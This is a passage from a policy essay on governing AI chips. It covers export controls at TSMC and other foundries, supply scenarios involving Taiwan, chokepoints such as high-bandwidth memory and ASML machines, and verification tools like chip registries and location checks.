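The split would strengthen Washington's control. The US government controls exports from TSMC's Taiwanese plants through a rule covering chips made with American technology, which works only while the plants use that technology and Taiwan's authorities cooperate. A chip shipped abroad from Phoenix is an American export regardless of whose technology made it, and American officials can search the plant and seize its records. Taiwan's government would lose some influence. It could still restrict the transfer of new manufacturing processes, but it could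 no longer stop most of the world's AI chips at its ports.

If production moved to Phoenix, inspection might become easier in one respect, because it would no longer raise the question of Taiwan's status. Most countries don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not simply sign a treaty and invite inspectors in. Other arrangements are possible, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites under one that includes the United States. But Beijing could object to any arrangement that treated Taipei as a government.

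The United States would then have to let foreigners check one of its most valuable factories. It accepted similar inspections from 1988, when a treaty on medium-range missiles let Soviet inspectors live near a rocket motor plant in Utah and check what left its gates. But a chip plant has more secrets to protect, including its yields.

### If several allied foundries shared the market

If Intel, Samsung and Rapidus all became serious suppliers, a buyer that TSMC refused could buy from one of them instead. If TSMC had 40% of the market, Samsung 25%, Intel 20% and Rapidus 15%, the concentration score would be 40² + 25² + 20² + 15² = 2,850, far below TSMC's score in packaging but still above the score for chip design software.

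The Sophgo case shows why the number of foundries matters. Suppose a front company has a 10% chance of fooling any one foundry's checks. If it can try four foundries with independent checks, its chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A foundry with empty production lines may also check customers less carefully than TSMC, which has more orders than it can fill.

The front company would have to adapt its design to each foundry's process, which can take years, so it could not try all four in a month. The foundries could also tell one another whom they had refused. If they did, and each turned away anyone another had refused, the chance would fall back towards 10%.

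Getting allied governments to follow the same rules may be harder. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would apply American controls to their equipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". The Netherlands already restricts ASML's sales to China, so the dispute is mostly about who sets the limits. South Korea and Japan could raise the same objection over their foundries.

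Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, opposes letting chipmaking spread. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". But at a minimum, he wants governments to allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to comply with a future verification system. Fabs in Texas or Hokkaido could meet that condition, and they would weaken control much less than one large foundry in a country that refused to take part.

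### If Taiwan's fabs stopped

A war, blockade or disaster that stopped Taiwan's fabs would leave control over new chips with the countries that still had plants. Outside China, most of the remaining plants would be in the United States and South Korea. Each chip would be worth more, so refusing to sell one would hurt the buyer more, but these governments would have far fewer chips to offer as a reward.

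That would undermine the bargain Belfield proposes, in which countries accept certified AI regulation in exchange for advanced chips. If a stoppage cut a complying country's imports from 100,000 chips a year to 5,000, for example, the country would face the same inspections and limits for a twentieth of the chips. It might also expect the United States to put its own buyers first, as American licence rules for sales to China already do.

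China's own fabs would make a larger share of the world's new AI chips, and nobody could check their output without Beijing's permission. The cause of the stoppage would therefore matter as much as its size. After an earthquake, American and Chinese officials could still negotiate, and both would have reasons to keep an existing agreement. Barnett thinks a direct war between the two countries would make even basic diplomacy infeasible. It could also push both to develop more powerful AI in the hope of gaining a military advantage.

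Losing Taiwan's chip production would make it easier to control new AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: controlling new chips, finding hidden chips, and preventing misuse of chips at monitored sites. They argue that governments could manage the first job even in the worst case, because there are few enough fabs that governments could halt production altogether. Losing Taiwan would unintentionally halt much of that production. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also consider banning all new AI chips if monitoring fails. But a treaty ban would apply to both sides, whereas a war could stop Nvidia's supply and leave much of Huawei's in place.

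The larger risk to control would come a few years after a stoppage, when governments hurried to build replacement fabs. Many would have a legitimate reason to build them and little patience for inspectors who slowed the work. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join an agreement, build up an AI chip industry and then withdraw, because fabs can produce chips for many years.

### If China ran Taiwan's fabs

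If China took over Taiwan and the fabs kept working, TSMC's plants would still make most of the world's AI chips in the same few places, but the power to deny those chips to others would pass from the United States to China. This is the clearest evidence that control depends on who has authority over the fabs rather than on how few there are.

Beijing's power would be limited, because the fabs would still need foreign parts, chemicals and engineers. Western governments could cut these off, and Beijing could withhold chips in return. That might allow a bargain in which China admitted inspectors and sold chips abroad in exchange for support. Each side could punish cheating within months, so such a deal could in principle last longer than one built on trust. But it would also reward conquest, which Taiwan's friends might find impossible to accept.

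Foreign buyers would also have reason to be wary of chips from a Chinese-run foundry. Ansari considers tampering at the design, packaging or foundry stage a more serious threat from a state than physical attacks on individual chips, because a hidden flaw could affect an entire production run. If an agreement relied on licence checks inside each chip, the United States would have to trust the foundry to build those checks honestly. China might have the same doubts about chips made in Arizona today, so the problem would affect any agreement in which one side made the other's chips.

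### Which chokepoints would remain?

Governments could also apply pressure at other points in the supply chain. The table estimates how soon each measure would affect a producer or buyer of AI chips.

| Measure | Who could use it | How soon it would hurt | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing orders at the foundry | Taiwan and the United States | At once, if the foundry also holds back wafers in progress | It disappears if the foundry does |
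| Refusing high-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States | About eight weeks without a stockpile, a year or two with a large one | Stockpiles, smuggling and new Chinese supply |
| Ending service for ASML's machines | The Netherlands and the United States | Weeks to months | It also stops chips for other products |
| Refusing new ASML machines | The Netherlands and the United States | Several years | Existing fabs keep running |
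| Refusing design software | Mainly the United States | Several years | Existing designs stay in production |

Control over high-bandwidth memory is the best substitute for control at the foundry. Packaging plants add this memory about eight weeks before an AI chip ships, so a buyer with no stock of it would soon run out of finished chips. Few products other than AI chips use it, so withholding it would do little harm to makers of phones and cars. SK Hynix had 50% of the market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Most production is in South Korea and would survive the loss of Taiwan, although Micron makes some of its memory on the island. A war could also interrupt shipments from South Korea.

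China's experience shows that a stockpile can delay the effect by more than a year. The United States tightened its controls on this memory in December 2024, but Huawei had stocked up and could still use foreign memory in 2026. The shortage is now serious. Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September 2026, and Chinese firms that buy the memory through unofficial channels can pay several times the normal price.

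China may eventually make enough advanced memory chips of its own. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT, the country's leading memory maker, had begun making an advanced type called HBM3E in small quantities. In October, according to Popa, Reuters's sources said that limited production was still up to two months away and that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips worked. SK Hynix's yield is around 70%, so at a yield of 25%, CXMT would have to make 2.8 times as many chips to get the same number of good ones.

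Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume by late November. But Huawei was already shipping its own brand of it without naming the manufacturer. If outsiders can't tell who makes Huawei's memory, they can't be sure how well the controls work.

ASML's machines give governments slower but more lasting control. Any company that wanted to replace TSMC at the leading edge would have to buy EUV machines from ASML, so ASML's sales records would show where new capacity was going. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a fab would be too big and complex. They recommend tracking the machines as well as the chips.

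Refusing to sell new machines doesn't affect a fab that already has them. It also can't add much pressure on China at the leading edge, since ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there. The MATCH Act would further restrict the older equipment that Chinese fabs use, including service for installed machines. ASML earned nearly a third of its revenue in China in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales will only make Chinese companies build their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, but China's effort to make its own memory suggests he could be right.

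These measures are also less precise than control through the foundry. TSMC can refuse one customer's chip and make the next customer's on the same machines. ASML can refuse to supply a fab, but it can't decide which AI developers that fab serves. A memory company knows which chip designer bought its product, but may not know which data centre will use it. Without the foundry, governments could still slow a country's chip industry, but would find it much harder to stop a particular company that broke a safety rule.

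### Who should be able to cut off the supply?

Moving production to Arizona would make control over chips more secure for the United States but perhaps less acceptable to other countries. Countries that import chips could see a treaty enforced from the United States as disguised American policy. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets a few chip-producing countries switch off chips remotely, and notes that the IAEA has no such power over a country's reactors. A state that feared a cut-off might stockpile chips or buy from Huawei, and either would weaken the treaty.

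Sharing the decision could help. Ansari describes a proposal that would require approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. Letting any one of four chipmaking countries cut off a buyer would allow the most hostile government to do so by itself, while requiring all four to agree would allow one friendly government to protect a buyer that cheated. Requiring three of the four to agree would reduce both problems. But the United States could still act alone under its own export law, so other countries would also need a credible promise of restraint from Washington.

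A shortage would make any such rule harder to maintain. Governments that needed chips for their armies and largest companies might drop safety conditions to get them, and a supplier might do the same to win a sale or an ally. Scarcity could also strengthen the conditions, because a buyer with only one possible supplier has to accept stricter terms. But the remaining suppliers would have to act together, since a single one that offered chips without conditions would attract all the buyers who disliked the conditions. Scher and Thiergart think shared export controls are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break them.

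### Designing an agreement that outlasts the fabs

A treaty that depended entirely on TSMC could fail within a day. But an agreement could use TSMC's fabs to help build records and checks that would still work after the fabs stopped.

A chip registry is the best example of a control that could outlast production in Taiwan. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, a registry that foundries and packaging plants started now would cover about 60% of that stock after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. If a war then stopped production, inspectors would still have the records, as long as someone kept copies outside Taiwan. If the registry began only after the fabs had stopped, inspectors would have to find nearly all those chips without production records.

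Inspectors would also need to know where the registered chips were. Servers at known locations can send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost under $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could support this check, so it doesn't require a new generation of chips. If an owner disconnected a chip, it would not reply, but the registry would show that it was missing.

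Finding chips that nobody registered is the weakest part of the system. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips, although nothing suggests that one owner holds them all.

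Satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, because they need unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling units much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If an owner hides a site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice.

This limit is already close to the number of chips needed to train a frontier model. Barnett says training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. Satellites would probably miss a cluster of 3,700. This could happen even if Taiwan's fabs kept running, but a registry that began early would leave fewer chips for anyone to hide.

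Inspectors would also have to check what the known chips were doing. Ansari reports that software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, in tests where nobody tried to fool it. Until researchers have tested these methods against cheating, inspectors would need access to the data centres, and in a dispute they might have to confirm that the owner had turned the chips off. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. But those countries were not at war with each other, and no inspection system is likely to survive a war between its two main members.

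An agreement should also state in advance what happens if supply collapses. Limits on existing chips could stay in force, with a fixed rule for sharing new ones, so that governments would not have to negotiate in a panic. Countries could agree to admit inspectors to any replacement fab from the start of construction, and ASML could withhold machines from countries that refused. Withholding machines would not work on SMIC, which already makes AI chips without EUV machines, so a treaty would need inspectors there before supply collapsed.
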